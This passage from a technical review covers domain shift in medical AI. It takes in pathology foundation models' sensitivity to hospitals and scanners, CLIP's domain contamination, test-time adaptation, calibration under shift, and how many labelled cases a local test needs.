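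A change in prevalence alone would have moved these two numbers in opposite directions, so the network must have become less accurate. It was useless on the 2025 patients, since the disease was present in 46% of those it flagged and 51% of those it cleared.

Banerjee and colleagues then built a version that used five of the twelve ECG leads, chosen by experts, and only the recordings at maximum effort. On the 2025 patients, the two shares were 75.0% and 76.0%. Both are large improvements, but they are still about 16 points below the same model's results for 2010.

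They also tested a system that finds the source of epileptic seizures in brain scans, training it on patients from one of two hospitals and testing it on patients from the other. On a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, a fine-tuned network averaged 77.2%, a system based on experts' rules averaged 78.9%, and a combination of the two averaged 90.2%. The hospitals supplied only 52 and 31 patients.

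These results support the use of expert knowledge more than the verdict on existing algorithms. Both deployments made comparisons with ordinary networks and rule-based systems, while the comparison with published single-source methods used retinal photographs. Banerjee and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative.

The heart case shows a shift that most of these algorithms were not built to handle. Before 2012, doctors sent patients for the confirming test only if the ECG showed one particular sign. Under a new policy, they then sent more patients without that sign, so the 2025 group included people with blocked arteries whose ECGs showed only subtler patterns. Adding 2010 data from more hospitals would not have helped if those hospitals had all followed the old policy, because such patients would have been missing from every training domain.

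## Does pretraining on very large datasets solve the problem?

Pretraining on very large datasets usually makes a model more accurate on new domains, but it doesn't solve the problem. On standard image benchmarks, much of the gain comes from pretraining data that already contain the supposedly new domains. In pathology, where the evidence is most detailed, foundation models still produce features that reveal which hospital a slide came from, and this can lead to wrong diagnoses.

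The case for pretraining is strong. If the pretraining data cover thousands of styles, cameras or stains, fewer images from a new site should differ from everything in the training data. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Models that start from CLIP now classify nearly every image in PACS correctly, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed. In tests by Gao and colleagues, CLIP also did far better than an ordinary network on images from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital.

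### Were the test domains really new?

One of the domains in PACS consists of sketches, which are common on the web, so they may not be new to a model that learned from web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination. It can occur even if the pretraining data contain no copies of the test images, because other images in the same style are enough.

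They measured its effect in three steps:

1. They labelled 19,000 images from a web dataset of about 200 million captioned images. The labels were "natural" (mostly photographs), "rendition" (sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures) and "ambiguous".
2. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort the whole dataset. The threshold was strict enough that 98% of the validation images classed as natural really were.
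3. They trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million images classed as natural, and again on equally large sets that included renditions.

At least 16 million images in the web dataset, about 8%, were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed images of the wrong domain from the test sets, and the table shows the average accuracy on these cleaned sets.

| Pretraining data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
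|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web dataset | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in pretraining, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. These models were much smaller than the largest in use and had low accuracy overall. But the relative loss on renditions was about the same for every dataset size from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. More photographs did help a little, in that models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

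Contamination makes a high score on PACS weak evidence that a model will perform well on images from a scanner or with a stain absent from its pretraining data. Contamination is not a problem for someone who only wants to classify sketches, since a model already trained on sketches is useful for that.

#### What does fine-tuning add?

Most recent domain generalisation methods start from CLIP and fine-tune it on the source domains. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether the fine-tuning teaches the model anything that carries over to a new domain. CLIP turns both images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to give an image and its caption similar ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers therefore gave each test image a score:

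alignment = cosine similarity between the embedding of the image and the embedding of "A photo of a [correct class]"

A high alignment score means that pretraining has already linked the image to its label. After the model was fine-tuned on the source domains, its accuracy on the hidden domain across five DomainBed datasets was close to zero for some images with low alignment and nearly perfect for those with high alignment. Having a very similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy much less well, so the model has to learn what the image shows as well as see the right kind of image during pretraining. The chemical foundation models in *BOOM* may have had the same problem.

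Teterwak and colleagues then divided the benchmarks into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. On the well-aligned images, recent methods did extremely well and sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain. On the poorly aligned images, every method did poorly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. This suggests that much of the recent progress on DomainBed comes from preserving what CLIP had already learned in pretraining.

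Some of the poorly aligned images may be hard to recognise or have the wrong label, which would lower any model's accuracy. The researchers make no claim about why an image is poorly aligned. A hospital also couldn't use the score to predict which of its images a model will get wrong, because calculating the score requires the correct label.

### Pathology foundation models

Developers pretrain pathology foundation models on tens of thousands to millions of tissue slides, without diagnostic labels. A laboratory then feeds its own slides through the model and trains a small classifier on the resulting features. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) points out that these models should generalise better to new stains and scanners than a network pretrained on photographs, because their training slides come from several centres.

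Foundation models, which are pretrained on very large datasets, do seem to cope better with unseen distributions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve of them with ordinary convolutional networks, using eleven realistic image disturbances and test data chosen to differ from the training data. The foundation models were consistently more robust. However, mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better, so increasing model size further may not help much.

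#### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether a model's features depend more on the tissue or on the hospital. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features. Their Robustness Index adds up the results over all patches:

R = (number of neighbours of the same class) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

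Suppose a patch of breast tissue from hospital A has these five nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Tissue | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colon | A |
| 2 | Breast | A |
| 3 | Colon | A |
| 4 | Breast | B |
| 5 | Colon | A |

Two neighbours share its tissue and four share its hospital, so R is 2/4 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the hospital shapes the features more than the tissue does.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches from patients with five types of cancer at five medical centres. The patches showed ordinary tissue from five organs, so classifying the cancer type meant recognising the organ. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. The table gives the index for four other models and the accuracy of simple classifiers (logistic regression) trained on their features.

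| Model | Robustness Index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

For all four models, the medical centre was easier to predict than the cancer type. With an older model, accuracy for the centre was much lower, at 69.2%, but accuracy for the cancer type was only 48.6%.

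To check whether information about the hospital causes errors, de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. In the example above, it would label the breast patch as colon by three votes to two, and all three wrong votes come from hospital A. The analysis covered only breast and colon patches, which all five centres had supplied, so if the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of the wrong votes would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong neighbours came from the same centre.

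#### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work to 20 models in a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a different version of the index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. In the example, only neighbour 4 counts towards SO, and neighbours 1, 3 and 5 count towards OS, so RI is 1/4 = 0.25. Neighbour 2 is left out because it shares both class and hospital, so we can't tell which made its features similar. This index runs from 0 to 1, and its values can't be compared with those of the earlier index.

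*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with the size of the pretraining dataset. This fits the idea that more data help, but the models with the most data also tend to differ in other ways, such as size and training method.

The number of slides may also matter less than the number of hospitals they come from. Most leading models were trained on slides from one institution or a few health systems, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). More slides from the same laboratories would add many patients but little new variation in staining. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), which summarises a review of the field, notes that millions of image patches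 may come from far fewer independent patients.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, describes an example from the benchmark in which a classifier confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

Kömen and colleagues tried to prevent such errors without retraining the foundation models. They used stain normalisation on the images and batch correction on the features to remove systematic differences between hospitals. These steps considerably reduced the risk of errors, but even together they didn't eliminate the drop in performance across hospitals. Batch correction can also require images from the new hospital, which domain generalisation rules out.

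### The same tissue on different scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so comparing hospitals doesn't show how much the equipment matters. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. They used five foundation models to predict whether each tumour had an EGFR gene mutation, which matters for treatment.

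The coefficient of variation for each specimen is the standard deviation of its scores from the six scanners, divided by the size of their average. If three scanners gave scores of 1, 2 and 3, the coefficient would be about 0.4. A perfectly consistent model would have a coefficient of 0. The table shows the results for 224 test specimens, with and without a remedy called ScanGen.

| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Variation without ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen |
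|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

All five models gave noticeably different scores to the same tissue. But the coefficient doesn't show how many patients would get a different result, and it can be large only because the average score is close to zero.

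ScanGen trains a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. The training makes the features of one specimen scanned on different machines more similar, and those of different specimens scanned on the same machine less similar. Variation fell for all five models and the AUC rose slightly, though for Prov-GigaPath variation fell by only 8%. When Carloni and colleagues trained with only three of the six scanners and tested on all of them, variation still fell by 27%, so some of the benefit carried over to new machines. They got the best results when the scanners used for training were dissimilar.

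By contrast, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours, using controlled changes of stain and scanner. It found encouraging robustness in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since the signs of a gene mutation in a tissue image are probably subtler than the differences between types of tumour. The measures also differ, which matters because a classifier can still put most tumours in the right class even if its scores shift slightly between scanners.

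Ebbert and Della Corte found that accuracy fell sharply even within one institution. They classified patches of prostate tissue as benign or as one of three cancer grades. The seven models were 72–80% accurate when training and test patches came from the same slide, but only 47–60% accurate on a slide absent from training. The benchmark has only nine slides, each from a different patient, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The drop also includes real differences between patients, in addition to any effect of staining or scanning.

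### Fine-tuning the models for robustness

Two studies from 2026 fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, so that any classifier built on them could benefit. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* says that paper doesn't explain its training method, and offers a fully described alternative called SPECTRA.

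SPECTRA uses a public set of tissue samples that researchers prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Software has lined up the resulting 91 slides, so the same location can be found on each. One training step works as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. For each tile from the first combination, the model has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 from the second.
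3. The training loss falls as the matching tile's features become more similar to those of the original and the other tiles' features become less similar.

In simplified form, the loss for one tile is

−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of the original tile and those of candidate j, s₊ is the similarity for the matching tile, and τ is a constant. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either of them doesn't help to find the match. The model has to use the tissue. Training changes less than 5% of the number of parameters in the original model and needs no diagnoses.

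Both studies report the PathoROB index for these five models:

| Model | Original index | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Two separate teams got closely matching results, which makes the improvement more credible. SPECTRA's scores are slightly inflated because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, but that seems unlikely to explain gains this large. Filiot and colleagues say their fine-tuning data included none of the five centres in PathoROB's Camelyon data, where Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.70. Fine-tuning didn't work as well for every model, as the older Phikon reached only 0.24.

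The gains on practical tasks were much smaller. Filiot and colleagues claim a 43% improvement in overall performance, but this figure appears to come from the models' ranks on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, a set of 63 slide-level tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. On another, which tests predictions of gene activity, the average correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, although one of the ten models did slightly worse on the third benchmark. SPECTRA also improved average results on gene activity and slide classification for every model, but calibration got worse for several.

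In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with strong augmentation instead of matched scans, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. These methods, like augmentation, would not correct for a change in prevalence or labelling.

### Is it harmful for features to reveal the hospital?

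A classifier can ignore information about the hospital even if its features contain plenty of it. Suppose it computes a score w·φ(x), which is a weighted sum of the features, and a new scanner adds the same list of numbers δ to the features of every image. The score then changes by

w·δ

For example, one feature might measure the darkness of the stain and another the irregularity of the nuclei. A classifier with a weight of 0 on darkness gives the same score however dark the stain is, though anyone could still identify the hospital from the darkness feature. The two robustness indices reflect how strongly the hospital affects the features, but they don't measure w·δ, which depends on the classifier.

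A model tends to give stain darkness little weight if tumours are equally common at every training hospital. If most tumours come from the hospital with the darkest stain, the model learns to treat darkness as a sign of tumour. BIFOLD describes an error of this kind on a malignant patch.

Some results support the view that the correlation causes most of the harm. In the tests by Ebbert and Della Corte, HistoEncoder had the highest accuracy on new slides (59.7%), although the slide could be predicted from its features more reliably than from any other model's (90.3%). Virchow2's accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%, even though the slide was harder to predict from its features (81.0%). In the SPECTRA experiments, the PathoROB index rose by 0.05 to 0.37, but the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification on the same data changed by at most half a percentage point. The SPECTRA result is weaker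 evidence if patches from the same hospital were available as neighbours, because a classifier can then do well without comparing tissue across hospitals.

However, balancing the diagnoses at the training hospitals removes only part of the risk. The average features of three hospitals differ in at most two independent directions, so a classifier trained on their data can learn to ignore only those two. UNI, for example, produces 1,024 features, and the stain at a fourth hospital may shift them in another direction, for which w·δ could be large. The scanner experiments by Carloni and colleagues show that new equipment can change a classifier's scores even when the tissue is identical. Nearest-neighbour methods have the further weakness that they compare all the features and can't learn to ignore any of them.

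A laboratory choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore prefer the one whose features reveal less about which hospital the data came from. But a high robustness index is a poor substitute for testing the finished classifier at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

### Chest X-rays and vision-language models

The evidence in radiology is thinner. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, compared two ways of pretraining the same small network, then trained it to recognise disease on NIH's chest X-rays and tested it on Stanford's CheXpert dataset. The AUC on CheXpert was 0.85 with pretraining on labelled photographs and 0.88 with pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays. When they trained only a simple classifier on the frozen features, the gap was wider, at 0.82 against 0.87. This suggests that pretraining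 on relevant images helps, but the records needed to calculate the variation between runs no longer exist, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Medical vision-language models learn from images and text together, as CLIP does. BIFOLD reports that models of this type were among the most robust in PathoROB. Bouaziz and colleagues trained one on pairs of X-rays and texts from the PadChest dataset, then tested whether it could match X-rays from another dataset, OpenI, to their own reports. The table shows how often the right report was among the model's top ten choices.

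| Pretraining of the image network | PadChest (15,000 candidates) | OpenI (6,800 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| None, choosing at random | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Photographs | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.26% | 0.22% |

The model was barely better than chance on the new dataset. But it also failed more than 99% of the time on PadChest, so the test is weak evidence of how much ability a good model would lose. The scoring was also very strict. Many healthy patients have nearly identical reports, and the model got no credit for choosing an equivalent one.

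The same study found that the features contained information about which folder of the OpenI dataset an image came from. The folders may not correspond to hospitals, so this is only a rough sign of a shortcut. The method that removed most of this information also reduced the model's usefulness the most, while adversarial training, the approach behind DANN, had a smaller effect on both. SPECTRA and ScanGen largely avoided this trade-off by using several scans of the same tissue, which show directly what should stay the same. Such data are harder to collect in radiology because repeated X-rays on different machines would expose patients to extra radiation.

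Vision-language models can also outline organs or lesions. *DistMedVL* (2026) tested a new model of this kind on ultrasound and colonoscopy datasets it had not been trained on. On breast ultrasound, the model scored 0.77 Dice points higher than an earlier vision-language model, and the paper reports larger advantages where the datasets differed more. Both are vision-language models, so this small gain doesn't measure how much pretraining on text contributes.

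## What can be done once data from the new site are available?

A hospital that wants to use a model can usually supply thousands of unlabelled scans right away and some confirmed diagnoses later. Unlabelled scans help most when they differ from the training images only in appearance, but some ways of using them make a model worse. Scans with confirmed diagnoses are far more useful for both measuring and improving the model's performance.

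### Retraining with unlabelled scans

Once unlabelled scans from the new hospital are available for training, the problem becomes domain adaptation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, measured how much such data help. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, including 600,030 patches from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, and compared ERM with three kinds of method:

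- **Alignment.** CORAL and DANN make the features from the training hospitals resemble those from the new hospital.
- **Self-training.** The network labels the new images itself, then trains on its own labels. Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student work this way.
- **Self-supervised pretraining.** SwAV first trains the network to assign differently altered copies of an image to the same cluster, which requires no labels. The network then trains on the labelled source images.

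The table gives scores on the new domains for three of the datasets.

| Method | Tumour patches, fifth hospital (accuracy, %) | Land use, later years (accuracy in the worst region, %) | Molecules, new scaffolds (average precision, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 26.6 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 19.7 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | Not tested |
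| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 27.5 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | Not tested |

Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM on the tumour patches and the satellite images. No method clearly beat ERM on the other six datasets, and every method did worse than ERM on molecules. Sagawa and colleagues note that the successful methods rely heavily on data augmentation, which is poorly developed for molecular graphs.

Even in the best result on tumour patches, the 600,030 extra patches seem to have added little to what a developer could achieve by simulating stains. All the methods in that column, including ERM, used strong image augmentation, which had already raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8%. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, stain augmentation reached 90.5% without any slides from the fifth hospital, although the two sets of experiments differ.

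Self-training can fail because the network is trained on its own labels, including the wrong ones. If it labels pale tumours as healthy, further training reinforces the error. FixMatch updates its labels continuously from the start of training, when the network is still inaccurate, whereas Noisy Student first trains a network fully on the labelled data. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Noisy Student did better.

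### Adapting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished model to each batch of new scans. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature h:

γ(h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and γ and β are numbers the network learned in training. The simplest adaptation method replaces μ and σ with values computed from a batch of new scans. If a new scanner raises a feature by 3 in every image, the batch mean also rises by 3, so subtracting it removes the scanner's effect exactly.

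This correction can go badly wrong when prevalence differs. Suppose a feature averages 10 in tumour patches and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Half of the training patches contain tumour, so μ is 5. A network that flags every patch above the mean wrongly flags 0.6% of healthy patches. At a hospital where only 10% of patches contain tumour, the batch mean is 1. If the network uses this new mean, it flags 31% of healthy patches, even though healthy and tumour patches look the same as before.

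*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on small photographs from ten classes. The original network was 95.0% accurate. When every image in a batch belonged to one class, recomputing μ and σ lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, although the images were otherwise unchanged. Real batches are rarely so extreme, but a day's scans from a screening clinic may come almost entirely from healthy people.

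They reduced the loss to 8 points by adapting only some of the features. Before deployment, they ran each class through the network separately to find the features that respond most to a change in class. The adapted network keeps the training values of μ and σ for those features and recomputes them for the rest. It also adapts fewer features in later layers, where the classes are more clearly separated.

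Their medical results were more encouraging. They trained a network to detect fatty liver on ultrasound images from a transplant centre, where 84% of images showed the disease, and tested it on images from another institution, where 69% did. Most adaptation methods matched or improved on the original network. However, the second institution's data came from only 55 patients, and the difference in prevalence was fairly small.

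Another common approach, entropy minimisation, adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p, which is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40% but 0.20 for 95% and 5%. Lowering it can make correct predictions more confident, but low entropy doesn't show that a network is accurate, because a network that confidently labels every scan as healthy also has an entropy of almost zero. Vianna and colleagues cite evidence that entropy minimisation favours the dominant classes.

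*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods for segmenting seven types of medical image and found that no approach was best in all conditions. Methods that alter the input image were more stable when the image's appearance changed only slightly. A hospital without labels for its own scans would struggle to tell which method suits them, or whether adaptation is doing harm.

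### Merging models from several hospitals

Privacy rules may prevent hospitals from pooling their scans, but each can train its own model and share the weights. Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, combine such models anew for every batch of scans at an unseen site. They run all the models on the batch, calculate each model's average entropy E, and give model k the weight

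αₖ = (1/Eₖ) / Σⱼ (1/Eⱼ)

If three models have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, their weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Each parameter of the merged network is the weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the three models.

A plain average of the parameters of models trained at different hospitals can fail because those parameters may be incompatible. For example, if two parameter vectors have equal magnitude but point 120° apart, their average has half that magnitude, which weakens the network's output. Ambekar and colleagues found that the models differed most in the final classification layer, so they calculate separate averaging weights for that layer.

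The tests covered five medical datasets and two versions of a network, which divide images into patches of different sizes. The method had the highest accuracy in all ten comparisons, but its lead over the best alternative was below one point in eight of them and never above 1.5 points. Only one dataset, a set of retinal photographs, used different medical centres as its domains. The others used differences such as cancer type or the direction of a CT slice. On the retinal photographs, the lead was 0.6 points for one version of the network and 0.3 for the other. These gains are too small to show that the method would help at a new hospital.

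Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on entropy is a limitation when the new data are very different. A model that is confidently wrong would receive a large weight.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may also want to use unlabelled scans to check a model before relying on it. One way is to work out how often the model is right from how confident it is:

1. Record the network's confidence in its prediction for each held-out image from the training hospitals.
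2. Choose a threshold so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy. If the network is 90% accurate, 90% of the images should be above the threshold.
3. Count the share of the new hospital's images above the same threshold. If it is 75%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate each predicted class separately. They tested this with several estimation methods on 197 shifts: 190 artificial alterations of photographs and seven skin lesion datasets from other institutions. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true scores.

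| Score being estimated | Average error, same calibration for all classes | Average error, separate calibration for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| AUC | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Precision | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

The best method estimated accuracy to within 2.9 points on average, which is close enough to reveal a large drop. But a hospital usually needs to know the sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model catches. Estimates of sensitivity were off by 15 points on average, which is too large an error for this purpose. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, testing the model on three confirmed cases would give an estimate with about the same average error.

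*Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports accurate estimates of segmentation performance on six medical datasets without using labels. However, an estimate based only on images cannot detect a change in labelling practice, because the scans and the model's confidence may stay the same even if radiologists at the new hospital outline tumours differently.

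### Flagging unfamiliar scans

A laboratory can also check whether new scans fall outside the range of its training data. *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization* (Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta, 2026) describes a retinal dataset, Messidor, with no images of new blood vessel growth, a sign of the most severe diabetic eye disease. A model trained only on Messidor has no examples of this sign to learn from, but the sign does appear in another dataset, EyePACS.

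One test compares a new dataset with the training data. It first describes each image by medically meaningful features, such as signs of bleeding. It then measures how far each training image is from the others, allowing for how much each feature normally varies, and uses these distances to set an expected range. The larger the share of new images within that range, the more similar the two datasets are.

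According to the paper, the range will include at least a chosen proportion of images from the original source, such as 95%. The printed algorithm doesn't seem to achieve this, because it takes one standard deviation on either side of a value near the middle. If the distances followed a bell curve, that range would include only about two-thirds of the source images. A laboratory should measure the proportion on held-out source images before using the test elsewhere.

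A useful test also needs features that capture only the differences that affect the diagnosis. The hospital can nearly always be identified from an X-ray, so a test that responded to any difference would flag nearly every X-ray from a new site, even if the model still worked well there.

### Correcting the predicted probabilities

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks to test which methods keep probabilities reliable on new data. Four of the tasks used medical images: chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other sites, mammograms from other scanners, and the Camelyon17 slides.

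The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If the scores for "tumour" and "healthy" are 3 and 0, the probability of tumour is 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2. The predicted class stays the same. Developers normally choose T using held-out images from the training hospitals, where the network may be more accurate than it will be elsewhere.

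Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding unrelated images to this held-out set improved calibration on new data. They used photographs of textures and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class, which penalises confident predictions on unfamiliar images. About one such image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. But adding these images often worsened calibration at the training hospitals.

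Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on new data, whichever correction the researchers used. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped, and worked best when the researchers applied temperature scaling to each model before averaging and left out the texture photographs.

Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in prevalence. Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 5% and nothing else changes. A patient's probability of disease that was 95% should now be 50%, and one that was 50% should now be 5%. Dividing the scores by T leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, whatever T is. Roschewitz and colleagues included changes in prevalence in the chest X-ray and retinal tests, but a hospital that knows its own prevalence should also correct for it directly.

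### How many labelled cases does a local test need?

To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs patients who have the disease. The number of positive cases required for a 95% confidence interval of ±d is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity. If p is about 0.90 and the hospital wants to know it to within 0.05, it needs 139 positive cases. The table shows how many consecutive scans it would take, on average, to find that many.

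| Prevalence | Scans needed for 139 positive cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 278 |
| 10% | 1,390 |
| 2% | 6,950 |
| 0.5% | 27,800 |

Halving the margin to 0.025 would require about four times as many cases. When the disease is rare, specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, about 6,800 of the 6,950 scans would come from patients without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.01.

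A smaller test can still reveal a serious failure. If the model catches only 18 of 30 patients with the disease, its estimated sensitivity is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.78. The hospital could then rule out a sensitivity of 0.90.

Taking 139 confirmed cases from the hospital's archive could save time, but the test would overestimate the model's sensitivity for subtler disease if doctors found those cases because the signs were obvious. Checking only the scans that the model flags is even less suitable, because it can't identify the patients the model missed.

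A local test also goes out of date. The ECG network trained on patients from 2010 became useless by 2025, after doctors changed which patients they sent for further tests. A hospital should repeat the test whenever its scanner, labelling guideline or referral policy changes, and occasionally when no change is known, since some changes are hard to notice.

### Fine-tuning on local cases

Labelled cases can also improve the model. In the Camelyon17 experiments, a single labelled slide from the fifth hospital raised accuracy there by about 12 points. A laboratory must use different patients for fine-tuning and testing, or the test will make the model look better than it is.

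Sagawa and colleagues also show how much labels can help. On the satellite photographs, the best method without labels for the new images reached 37.8% accuracy in the worst region, while ERM trained on those images with their true labels reached 58.7%. On the camera traps, labelling photographs from thousands of extra cameras raised macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0, while none of the methods that used them without labels beat ERM. Both experiments used far more labelled images than most hospitals could provide, so they give little evidence of how much a few dozen labelled cases would help.

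With only a few dozen labelled cases, adjusting the alarm threshold or recalibrating the probabilities is usually safer than retraining the whole network. These adjustments change only one or two numbers, so they are less likely to fit the peculiarities of a few patients. However, they can't teach the model to recognise a kind of lesion that was absent from its training data.

### Measuring a few new compounds

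Chemists usually know the structures of the molecules they want to test, so unlabelled data are easy to get. The WILDS results suggest that structures alone help little, since every method that used them did worse than ERM. The more promising approach is to make and measure a few compounds from the new series, then retrain the model with the results.

A few measurements may be enough to correct a consistent error. Suppose a model's predictions of lipophilicity for a new scaffold are too high by an average of 0.5 log units, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. With ten measurements, a chemist could estimate the average error with a standard error of about 0.19, which is precise enough to detect it and subtract it from later predictions.

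Ten compounds with varied side chains would reveal more than ten near-copies, because they would show whether the error is about the same throughout the series. Chemists looking for extreme values should include some compounds they expect to be extreme, since training on such molecules usually helped in the *BOOM* experiments.
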